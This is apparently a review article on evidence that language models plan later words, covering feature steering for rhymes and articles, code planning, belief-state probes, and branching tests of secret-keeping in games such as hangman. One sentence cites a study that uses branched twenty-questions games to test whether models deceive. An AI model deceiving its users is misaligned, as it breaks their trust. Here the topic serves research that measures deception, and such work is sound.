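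Some results look like backward planning on a small scale. One story normally continued with a girl who saw a cat and started to follow it. Strengthening the "night" feature changed this to "saw a cat in the night". Strengthening a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "a recurring dream". In other cases the model inserted the word where it didn't fit, or repeated it until the sentence stopped making sense.

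Larger models included the word and adapted the phrase before it more often. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10% of the continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context. Some of the failures may be due to strong steering, which can damage a sentence that weaker steering would have left intact. Because the experimenters activated the features themselves, a phrase like "in the night" shows that a feature can also produce the words that usually accompany its word, but not that Qwen3 normally prepares its sentences this way. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features work by making familiar phrases that end in the word more likely. That would be planning two or three words ahead, which is much less than a line of verse requires.

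## Do models choose earlier words to suit a later one outside poetry?

It is hard to tell whether a model chose the earlier words in a line of verse to suit the rhyme, because most phrases suit many endings. Grammatical agreement gives a clearer test. A model that reliably writes "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "banker" must already have some information about the noun when it writes the article. At the point where the model chooses the article, the noun is only two tokens ahead, which is the shortest distance that counts as planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

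### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". A second task used small subtractions. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is 1", but if the answer is any other number, it should write "are". A third task, in Spanish, described objects whose names take either "el" or "la", such as "el pulpo" ("the octopus").

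The table gives each model's recall, which is the share of examples needing a form on which the model produced it.

| Task | More common form | Rarer form |
|---|---|---|
| a/an | "a": above 80% in every model | "an": never in the 0.6- and 1.7-billion models, rising through 4 and 8 billion, above 80% at 14 billion |
| is/are | "are": high in every model | "is": the two smallest models fail, 4 billion just below chance, perfect from 8 billion |
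| el/la | "el": fairly high but never perfect | "la": improves with size but never exceeds 60% |

Only the rarer form, "an", gives much evidence about planning, because a model that always wrote "a" would be right on 77% of the English descriptions without using any information about the nouns. It would do even better on ordinary text. *Automated Postediting of Documents*, a study of how programs might choose articles, found that "a" made up 28.2% of the articles in Wall Street Journal text and "an" 4.6%.

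The smaller models usually had the information needed to produce the later word, but they couldn't use it one word earlier. Given the right article, models above four billion parameters produced the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and smaller ones did so fairly often. In the subtraction task, every model gave the right number after the right verb.

To see how the successful models chose the right article, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features of the planned word that were active on the last word of the prompt, before the article. A feature qualified if it promoted the expected noun or its first few letters, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that most activated the feature. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

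Removing the features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models that often got it wrong. When the right article was "a", neither change had much effect. This makes sense if a model writes "a" by default and needs information about the noun only to write "an". As a control, the researchers changed randomly chosen features. Removing those occasionally did harm, but strengthening them did not help.

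In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, far fewer planned-word features were active on the "an" examples they got wrong than on those they got right. This suggests that the models fail at least partly because they don't represent the noun strongly enough before choosing the article.

### Does the noun really choose the article?

A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" just because its direction resembles the one the output layer uses for "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planned-word features while freezing all the others, so that the change could affect the output only directly. Removing the features did much less harm than when the other features could respond, and strengthening them lowered the probability of the right article about as often as it raised it. So most of the effect must pass through other features, including some that promote a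 particular article.

They also strengthened planned-word features in the middle of children's stories. The models then often wrote the planned noun, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. The features seem to represent the noun itself and to affect the article only where the sentence already calls for one.

A model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word that starts with "an". This is less plausible for "there is 1", where removing the features for the number also made "is" less likely and strengthening them made it more likely. The more common form, "are", again hardly changed.

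The Spanish task gave no such support. Changing the features had little effect, mainly because few planned-word features were active. The active ones often responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender and so cannot determine the article by itself. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese, so the result may reflect weak Spanish more than an absence of planning.

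In Chinese, a noun that follows a number needs a matching measure word, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that required different measure words and replaced the planned-noun features in one sentence with those from another. This produced the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models. Direct effects alone produced it about half as often, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the English findings are not limited to "a" and "an".

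### Steering towards an answer

Maar and colleagues tested how 23 models choose between "a" and "an", without using features. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and collected questions that strongly suggest one noun or the other. For each pair, they built a steering vector as they had for rhymes, using 13 questions about each noun, and added it at a single token near the end of a new question.

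Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made the models answer "whale" more often. It also made them write "a" more often and "an" less often, and the pattern held in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues count this as backward planning because the article comes before the noun.

Steering changed the articles more reliably than the nouns. When a question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the new noun much less often than a question written for the new noun did. Steering worked better on neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" Maar and colleagues think the planned answer is probably spread over several positions and layers, so a change at one of them affects only part of it.

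The two nouns in a pair always take different articles, so the vector, which is the average difference between their questions, may include information about the article as well as the noun. Adding it could then change "an" to "a" directly, whether or not the model normally works out the article from the noun. Researchers could avoid this confound by building the vector from questions with plural answers, such as "elephants" and "whales", and testing it on questions with singular ones.

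A smaller experiment with Gemma3 27B addresses part of this problem. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". When Maar and colleagues steered the model from 3 towards 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of its answers to this question and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". So the steering must have changed the number directly, not only through the verb.

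Steering worked unusually well on the keys question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, it produced "is" only 9.4% of the time. There were ten such questions, so if the one about the keys was among them, it accounts for nearly all of that figure. In the other direction, from 1 towards 3, steering changed the verb to "are" in 53% of answers but never produced the number 3. The vector can evidently change the verb without making the model produce the new number. Similarly, a vector for "whale" could change the article without making the model produce "whale".

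### A mixture of nouns can choose the right article

Even if the expected noun helps determine the article, the model may not have selected that noun yet. The invented probabilities below show what a model might assign to possible continuations of "Someone who handles financial records is" before it writes the article, and how those probabilities change if researchers remove one noun and rescale the rest to add up to one.

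| | Original | Without "accountant" | Without "auditor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant | .40 | – | .47 |
| auditor | .15 | .25 | – |
| bookkeeper | .25 | .42 | .29 |
| banker | .20 | .33 | .24 |
| Total for "an" | .55 | .25 | .47 |
| Total for "a" | .45 | .75 | .53 |

The nouns that begin with a vowel have a total probability of .55, so "an" is more likely than "a" even though no single noun reaches .5. By the same identity, an ordinary predictor looks like a planner when it chooses "an." Studies of human readers' brain responses to "a" and "an" have the same limitation.

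If the model holds a mixture of possible nouns, removing "accountant" leaves the vowel-initial ones with a total of .25, so the model would choose "a". A model that had already chosen "accountant" as its target would also tend to switch to "a" once researchers removed that word. Hanna and Ameisen's removal experiment therefore fits both a target and a mixture.

Strengthening a noun has the same problem. Suppose a model wrongly favours "a" because it gives "accountant" .20, "auditor" .10, "bookkeeper" .40 and "banker" .30. If strengthening the features multiplies the weight of "accountant" by five, the vowel-initial nouns rise from .30 to .61 after rescaling, and the model switches to "an". (Multiplying a feature by five need not multiply a probability by five, but any large enough increase will do.)

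Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features for the expected noun. Removing the runner-up would be more informative. In the table, removing "auditor" is enough to change the article to "a", even though "accountant" is still the most likely noun. If the model had chosen "accountant" as its target, removing "auditor" should not change the article.

A newer study found a mechanism that could combine several nouns in this way. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined three models of one to three billion parameters. They first trained a classifier on the models' internal vectors for words to tell whether a word begins with a vowel sound or a consonant sound. The training words were all ones whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". On 41 to 50 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university",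 the classifier made no mistakes in one model, two in another and one in the third. The models thus represent the sound that determines the choice between "a" and "an" along a single direction, separately from spelling.

Kim and Lee then trained a map from the model's activations just before it wrote "a" or "an" to the activations it would use one token later to predict the next word. The actual next word was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time. When they changed the activations along the direction for the predicted word's sound, the article switched in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. The same method switched the article in 86% of cases in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 75% in a French model and 66% in an Italian model.

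This is strong causal evidence that the models choose the article using a forecast of the next word's sound, but it does not show that the forecast contains only one word. Kim and Lee trained the map to match the model's whole probability distribution over next words, so the map would work equally well if the model spread its probability across four words. They also steered the sound rather than the noun, and "accountant" and "auditor" both start with a vowel sound. A weighted average of the sounds of all four candidates would be enough to choose the article.

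Kim and Lee kept only places in Wikipedia where the model's first choice was the right article and, after it, the right next word. Their results show how models choose "an" when they do choose it, but don't measure how often they succeed in doing so. The results therefore do not contradict the failure of the smallest Qwen3 models to write "an" at all. Keeping only the predictable words also makes a single dominant candidate more likely than in ordinary text.

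### Forcing the wrong article

Researchers can learn more by writing the wrong article themselves and letting the model continue. After "Someone who handles financial records is a", a model with the original mixture and good grammar should drop "accountant" and "auditor" and write "bookkeeper" 56% of the time and "banker" 44%. A model with "accountant" as its target might still produce it, either by breaking the rule ("a accountant") or by inserting another word ("a certified accountant").

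Hanna and Ameisen ran this test on their descriptions. After the wrong article, the best models produced the expected noun in 30% to 40% of cases, both when the right article was "a" and when it was "an". Random guessing would almost never produce that noun, since the model could write any word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models sometimes plan so strongly for a word that they write it even when it conflicts with the article. The true figure could be higher, because they checked only the next word and would have counted "a certified accountant" as a failure.

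But a noun can also persist because the model's grammar is weak. In the original mixture, "accountant" is 1.6 times as likely as "bookkeeper". If the wrong article reduces the weight of "accountant" by a factor of less than 1.6, "accountant" remains the model's first choice, although the model never settled on it. If a description leaves only one sensible noun, that noun may be a hundred times as likely as any other and remain the first choice even in a model with quite good grammar. To interpret the 30% to 40%, researchers would need to know how strongly each model avoids "a" before a vowel when the context favours no particular noun.

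The subtraction task shows that persistence can be misleading as evidence of planning. Given the wrong verb, the smaller Qwen3 models still produced the right number almost every time, in sentences such as "there are 1 dog". Judged by persistence, they would be the best planners in the family, but the smallest of them could not choose "is" to suit the number. They did not need to store the answer before the verb, because they could do the subtraction again after it.

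The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, which always chose the right verb on their own, were much less accurate when given the wrong one. Given "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was. These models match the verb to the number that follows, but they also change the number to fit a verb they are given. They may do this more often because their grammar is better, so their lower accuracy does not show that they had not represented a number beforehand. When Maar and colleagues forced "is" on Gemma3 27B, it never wrote "1", so the pattern does not depend on size alone.

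### Planning and improvisation in code

Dependencies in computer code can stretch further than the one between an article and its noun. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) studies agents that edit programs and run tests over many steps, and finds that probes can predict the outcome of an edit up to 25 steps ahead. This alone does not show that the model uses the information the probes detect.

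*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies the same causal criteria to code as to Gemma-2-2B's couplet about the carrot. A planning feature must promote a later token, and suppressing the feature early must change the words leading up to that token and remove the token itself. If a feature promotes a later token but affects it only from the position just before that token, the researchers call this improvisation. In the couplet, for example, features for phrases about compulsion, such as "had to" and "must", helped produce "habit" at the final step. The researchers give no verdict if the later token already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature produces nonsense.

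For code, the researchers took 60 short Python exercises, each with tests, that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B had solved. They could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The model sometimes switched between the two within one program.

In one exercise, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It began with "digits.sort()". Just before it wrote "digits", a feature that promotes "sort" was active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model instead began with "max_num = 0", and its program, which found the largest single digit, failed the tests. The word "sort" was not in the prompt, and the model had already read the whole task, so it seems to have chosen "digits" for the sake of "sort".

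Another exercise was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The model wrote "sorted(marks" and then the comma needed before the argument "key=lambda x: x[1]". Suppressing features for "1" made it close the bracket instead. The comma plays the same role as "an" before "accountant".

One result casts doubt on the criteria. The model solved an exercise on tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and the researchers traced its plan for the "2" to a feature at the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". The model had not yet read "tetrahedral" at that point, so the feature cannot have represented part of the formula. Suppressing it still changed the program enough to meet the criteria. A feature can therefore pass both tests because it happens to promote a common token and disturbs the output when suppressed.

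The researchers then compared the tuned model with its base version, which had not been instruction-tuned. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because six failures distributed at random among the 24 exercises would all fall among the 13 planning exercises only about 1.3% of the time. But the planning exercises may simply be harder, and the tuned model's perfect score means little because the researchers chose exercises that it had solved.

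The base model's mistakes are more informative than its score. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign, and the minus sign led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. This looks like competition between two weighted candidates, although the doubt about the "2" applies here too. On the largest-number exercise, the base model aimed for "max" and never sorted the digits. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps a model select the right token to aim for but does not create planning.

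Hanna and Ameisen found that the effect of instruction tuning on Qwen3 models depended on the task. Where "an" was correct, base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters wrote it slightly more often than the tuned versions did, but only tuned models learned to write "is" reliably. The researchers attribute this to the training data, since sentences with "a" and "an" resemble the text that base models learn from, while instruction tuning focuses partly on arithmetic.

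## What evidence is there that models keep several continuations open?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the base version of Gemma-2-2B had features for both a "2" and a minus sign in one formula. So a model can represent two continuations at once. But this doesn't show that both remain possible, or that the model chooses its words to keep them possible.

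Each of these can be true without the others. A text may still allow "habit" when the model doesn't represent it. The model may also still represent "habit" after writing "like a starving", even though those words practically rule it out.

### Twenty questions

Some of the behavioural evidence comes from guessing games such as twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A person picks an object and keeps it for the whole game. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot instead makes each answer fit the earlier ones, so the set of objects it could name shrinks as the game goes on.

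"Role Play with Large Language Models" describes a test using the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot is asked to think of an object and answer questions about it. At the end, the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply. The paper reports that the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the same answers. If it had chosen an object at the start, it should name that one every time.

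They give no counts and take no position on whether the model represents the objects. The test shows that several objects remained possible, but the model may have looked for a suitable one only when asked. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a teaching app and compares it to a version described by physicist John Wheeler, in which nobody picks an object at the start and the answers gradually produce one.

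### Secret numbers and hidden words

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, gave 17 models a conversation in which the assistant had just agreed to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. They asked 200 times whether the number was 1, restarting from that same point each time, and then did the same for 2 through 10. If a model has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, its ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1.

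The total was below 0.05 for 11 of the models, which almost always answered "no". A version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.98, but a total near 1 doesn't show that a model had chosen a number, because a model that answered "yes" at random 10% of the time would also score 1. GPT-4o's total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from, 1.6 with five and zero with thirty, so its score near 1 with ten numbers was probably a coincidence.

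The researchers themselves wrote the line in which the assistant says it has thought of a number, so models that normally reason before replying had no chance to choose one at that point.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had models start and host games of hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one they asked the model for its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates, chosen to fit the game so far, included the word the model had revealed. A model passed if it confirmed only that word. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

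All four models write private reasoning before they reply. Baldelli and colleagues normally deleted this reasoning after each turn, as many chat systems do, but they also tried keeping it. The table shows how often each model passed in 50 conversations per condition.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning deleted | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning deleted | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
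| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 2% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 12% | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 14% | 82% |

When the reasoning is kept, a model can write its secret there, where the player can't see it, so the high scores in those columns reflect explicit plans rather than hidden ones.

The models also failed in different ways. In hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words, so more than one was still possible. GPT-OSS 20B tended to reject every candidate, including the word it had named in the other branch. Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure whether or not it would have kept to that illness.

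*Lying to Win* similarly copies games of twenty questions into parallel branches to test whether models deceive. Contradictory answers across branches don't prove deception by themselves, because a model that never chose an object could also give them.

### Contradictions within a game

In another test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o had to imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When the researchers named the imagined object in every question, it still contradicted itself in 158. Contradictions in this game are therefore poor evidence that the model had not chosen an object, since it may just be bad at answering the questions.

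Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, used a game in which they could calculate exactly which secret numbers were still possible. The host picks one of the 27,216 five-digit numbers with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. In November 2026, they played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode as the host, always guessing a number that fitted all the answers so far.

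In each of five games, ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number. Its answers became contradictory at turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. The researchers asked for its number at the end of each game. In four games, it gave a number that contradicted most or all of its answers, and in the fifth it replied that it had forgotten.

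Some of these contradictions could be scoring mistakes, since models have trouble comparing digits. But a model that had kept a number and scored it badly should still have been able to name it at the end, and that number should have fitted most of its answers.

A model can also keep several secrets possible without contradicting itself. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that picks a number at random from those still possible, answers as if that were its secret, and picks again on the next turn. The player needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as with an honest host. Consistent answers in a single game therefore can't show that the host had chosen a number. Researchers have to copy the game or regenerate its ending, as in the tests of hangman and twenty questions.

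### Why a secret is harder than a rhyme

In the carrot couplet, "grab it" remains in the text and narrows the ending to a few words. With a secret number, the text contains no such cue, because an opening such as "I've picked a number" fits all 27,216 possible numbers equally well.

Baldelli and colleagues prove that this creates a problem for a model that can use only the visible conversation. Suppose the hangman board reads "c a _" and the player guesses "t". The host must accept the letter if the secret is "cat" and reject it if the secret is "car". The model computes its reply from the same text in both cases, so it gives each reply the same probability in both and can't be reliably right about both words.

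The proof assumes that either word could be the secret, so it rules out a free choice that leaves no trace in the text, but not a choice that the text determines. A model could work out "cat" from the opening of the game, much as Haiku works out "rabbit" from "grab it", and retrieve it on every turn. That model would pass the test, even though it would pick "cat" whenever a game opened that way.

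The secret could still vary from game to game, because the sampler may pick different opening words and the model could work out a different secret from each. Shanahan and colleagues mention the similar possibility that a model might record its object in coded form in the visible dialogue.

Failing at these games is weak evidence about whether a model aims at a rhyme, because a model that can't keep an arbitrary number in memory may still aim at an ending that the visible text suggests.

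### Finding where an outcome becomes fixed

The branching in the hangman test happens at one point, but researchers can also branch a text at every token to see when its outcome becomes fixed. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* did this with GPT-3.5 in four steps:

1. The model writes one answer to a question, taking its most probable token each time.
2. At each position, the researchers list the tokens that had a probability of at least 5%.
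3. They put each of these tokens in that position and sample 30 continuations.
4. They record the final answers and weight them by how probable each continuation was.

This gives a distribution of final answers at every position. Several outcomes are still possible where the distribution contains several answers, and the outcome is fixed where nearly all continuations reach the same answer.

One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. But when the model named the actress in its reasoning, it wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and after that almost every continuation gave Mia Sara as the answer. Some answers depended on less obvious choices, such as whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by" in one arithmetic problem.

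The researchers examined 30 examples for each of seven tasks. They found sudden changes in 63% of the examples in a task about the last letters of names, but in none of the coin-flip examples. In the task closest to a couplet, the model was given the first sentence of a story and two possible endings, and had to write a story that finished with one of them. Only 7% of these stories had a sudden change.

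That could mean the ending was usually settled before the story began. In most texts without a sudden change, across all the tasks, the model favoured a single outcome throughout. But only one of the two endings made sense, so the model may have preferred it from the start. The search for sudden changes could also miss a story that drifted slowly towards one ending.

Thirty samples also give a noisy estimate. If half of all continuations lead to one answer, the measured share will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, which can look like a real shift from one token to the next. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is 1.6 points. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) took up to 1,000 samples per alternative token and found that the distribution mostly stayed flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp changes. The smaller jumps in earlier results were largely sampling noise.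 The study covered only multiple-choice questions and two eight-billion-parameter models, so nobody yet knows whether the same holds for stories or poems.

Resampling shows which outcomes remain possible, but not whether the model represents them. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) applied the same idea to sentences whose grammar could be read in two ways. Some completions fitted one reading and some the other, and the researchers concluded that the models tracked both readings in parallel. The same completions could also occur if a model settled on a reading only as it sampled the next few words.

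### Do activations reflect the open outcomes?

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these distributions with the activations of Llama-3.2 3B. In one problem, the model had to calculate the percentage profit or loss on a book. It could still reach the correct answer, a 3% profit, until it wrote "loss". After that, nearly every continuation ended with a 3% loss.

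The researchers tried to steer the model towards the correct answer from each position. This worked fairly often before the word "loss" and almost never after it. They conclude that steering works best before a model has committed to an answer. But "loss" was already in the text by then, so the steering may have failed because it had to overcome the written words as well as any hidden commitment.

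They also trained probes on ten problems to predict the whole distribution of final answers from Llama's activations at one token. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2 2B's activations as it read the same text. The probes' error, measured as the divergence between the predicted and actual distributions, was 0.11 for Llama's activations and 0.19 for Gemma's. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain some information about its possible answers that another model doesn't get from the text. Part of the gap might arise because Gemma is smaller and extracts less information from text.

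This is evidence that Llama represents how likely each answer is. It doesn't show that Llama uses this information to choose its next word, because the researchers did not change the predicted distribution and look for an effect.

### Information about paths not taken

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for unused alternatives without training a probe for each one. They trained a network to compress a large block of activations into one of a limited number of codes, from which it could roughly reconstruct the block. They then measured how much one code reveals about another, using mutual information:

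I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], summed over every pair of codes *a* and *b*.

If two codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a) p(b) and the result is zero. The more one code helps predict the other, the higher the result.

To measure how far ahead a model prepares, researchers estimated the mutual information between an encoding of everything the model had computed before its first new token and encodings of the final layer at later positions. They trained small models, with the same design as the smallest GPT-3, on two artificial tasks, the first of which was to continue sentences from an invented grammar. On that task, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, so the early activations were mainly informative about the next few tokens.

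In the second, the models had to find a path through a network of numbered points, and their early activations stayed informative about later steps. When the path had two intermediate points, these activations were more informative about the second than the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also note that the last step may just be less uncertain. As with probes, the early activations could help predict a later step without causing it.

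Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. For puzzles the model solved, the researchers measured how much the early activations revealed about the correct path it did not take and how much they revealed about the decoy. The table gives the ratio of the two. "Several tokens" means the model was trained with multi-token prediction.

| Points in the path | Training | Unused correct path compared with decoy | Puzzles solved |
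|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models retained more information about the correct path they didn't use than about the decoy. This is evidence that they represented an alternative. This representation may be a by-product of solving the puzzle, since a model that works out which points lead to the goal will find points on both correct paths.

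The ratios don't show how much information the models retained. A ratio of 7.6 could come from 0.76 bits against 0.1, or from 0.076 against 0.01. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use only relative comparisons because compression discards information and the number of codes limits the measure's maximum. The measure also averages over many puzzles, so the same result could come from weak information about the alternative in every puzzle or strong information in a few.

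### Representing possibilities without choosing one

We have a general reason to expect a good predictor to represent several possibilities. Suppose a hidden process writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and keeps repeating these three steps. A reader who sees only part of the sequence has to work out which step comes next. The reader's probabilities for the possible steps are called a belief state.

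After each new digit, the reader multiplies each step's probability by the chance of that step producing the digit, moves each probability to the next step, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If the reader starts with no idea which step is current, two short sequences lead to quite different beliefs.

| Digits seen | Belief about the next step | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after that is 1 |
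|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Certainly the random digit | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | Half the fixed 0, half the fixed 1 | 50% | 75% |

Both beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after. A model that kept only its next-digit probabilities would lose that difference.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from processes like this one and found that a linear map could recover the belief state from the activations. One process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Differences between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the model's representations of them, while differences in next-token predictions accounted for 31%. The model had therefore kept information that was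 useful only for predicting tokens after the next one.

Later work found similar representations in ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes, most of which they had designed for the study. At the best layer, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief state. The researchers also changed the part of the activations that the probes had identified. When the researchers inserted an unrelated belief, predictions became much worse, but they stayed close to normal in the main patching and steering tests. The models seem to use these beliefs, at least for artificial sequences they can already predict well.

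There is less evidence from natural language. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text whose features depended on a hidden variable with eight states, and found a noisier version of the beliefs an ideal reader would have. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a model already trained on ordinary text for groups of features that might represent beliefs. Only one group had support from both prediction and intervention.

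In a couplet, the hidden cause could be the ending the poet had in mind. A model trained on finished poems could then represent both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings, each with a weight, and the weight on "rabbit" would rise sharply once the sampler had picked "like a starving". Such a model represents alternatives but doesn't favour words that would keep them possible.

### Does any study find words chosen to keep options open?

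None of these studies shows that a model writes certain words because they keep several endings possible. Resampling measures how the text can still continue after the model has written a word, and probes and mutual information measure what the activations contain. To show that, researchers would also have to compare each phrase with others the model could have written, for example by the hedging score, and show that the model is more likely to write a phrase because it leaves more endings possible.

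The closest evidence comes from the guessing game with five-digit numbers, where it is easy to identify which answer leaves more numbers possible. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that always gives the answer compatible with the most remaining numbers. This host never contradicts itself, but the player needs 8.37 guesses on average, 41% more than with an honest host.

ChatGPT did not behave like this host. After a typical first guess, the answer that rules out the fewest numbers leaves at least 6,300 possible, but ChatGPT's first answer left only 3,864 in two of the games and 1,272 in another. Until it contradicted itself, its answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would. It also never accepted a guess as correct, even though every guess before the first contradiction fitted all its earlier answers. This prolonged the games without keeping options open, because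 each contradiction left no possible number.

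## What experiment would tell a held target from preserved options?

Most of the couplet experiments change the rhyme sound, and a model can switch to a new sound whether it is aiming at one word or keeping many words possible. A more informative study would keep the sound fixed, change which endings the prompt favours or allows, and test whether the words before the ending change too. This section proposes such a study, which nobody has reported running. The design combines published methods, and the figures in its examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

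Gemma-3-27B would be a good model to start with. Its weights are open, and it can use information about the rhyme from the line break, where researchers can intervene without changing the word that sets the rhyme.

### Prompts that vary two things

The study varies how strongly the prompt favours one ending and how many endings are acceptable. It controls the strength by changing the first line. For example, "She reached to find the lamp in fright" suggests "light", while "She felt a sudden sense of fright" suggests no particular word.

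Researchers should measure how strongly a first line suggests an ending by asking people, or several other models, to supply the last word of the second line. Maar and colleagues instead sampled 500 second lines from the model they were testing. That would not work here, because a model with a held target would nearly always end on it, however weakly the first line suggested it. Suppose 35% of the people choose "light". If the tested model also ends on "light" 35% of the time, it cannot have fixed one ending at the line break. If it does so 97% of the time, it may have committed to "light" because of a slight preference, or it may prefer "light" more strongly than the people did.

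The experimenter uses an instruction to control the number of acceptable endings. The prompt asks for a four-line poem and adds either "The second line must not end on 'sight' or 'flight'" or the same sentence with "fourth" in place of "second". Because only that word differs, the two prompts match almost exactly in length, word frequency and predictability. The favourite never appears in either prompt, so the model cannot copy it from there.

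The strong and weak versions of each first line should be matched more carefully, so that they end on the same word, have the same number of tokens, use words of similar frequency, and are about equally predictable to the model. Banning endings also raises the favourite's share. If "light" has 35% and the banned words have 30% between them, the ban raises "light" to 50%. Researchers would therefore have to collect people's choices under each ban, and pick first lines so that strong and weak favourites occur with both many and few acceptable endings.

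### A specificity score for the words in between

To measure whether a line leads to one word in particular, researchers can take the words before its last word and remove everything that came earlier, as in the regeneration test. They then give this fragment, *m*, to a separate model. Let q(y | m) be the probability that the separate model ends the line on *y*, and let q₀(y) be its average probability for *y* after neutral fragments of the same length. The gain for *y* is

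G(y) = log q(y | m) − log q₀(y).

The specificity score for a candidate target *g* is its gain minus the average gain of *K* rivals:

S = G(g) − [G(r₁) + … + G(r_K)] / K.

The rivals are acceptable endings that are about as likely as *g* after neutral fragments. In this example, all four words have a probability of .010 after neutral fragments, and the logarithms are natural.

| | After "and fumbled for the" | Gain | After "and could not bear the" | Gain |
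|---|---|---|---|---|
| light (candidate) | .080 | 2.08 | .030 | 1.10 |
| night | .004 | −0.92 | .030 | 1.10 |
| sight | .002 | −1.61 | .060 | 1.79 |
| flight | .001 | −2.30 | .015 | 0.41 |
| Average of the rivals | | −1.61 | | 1.10 |
| Specificity score | | 3.69 | | 0.00 |

A score of 3.69 means that "and fumbled for the" favours "light" over a typical rival by a factor of about 40. "And could not bear the" scores zero because it makes all four words more likely but, on average, doesn't favour "light" over the other three. A fragment that made none of the words more likely could also score zero, so researchers should also report the average gain across all the acceptable endings. That average is −0.69 for the narrow phrase and 1.10 for the open one.

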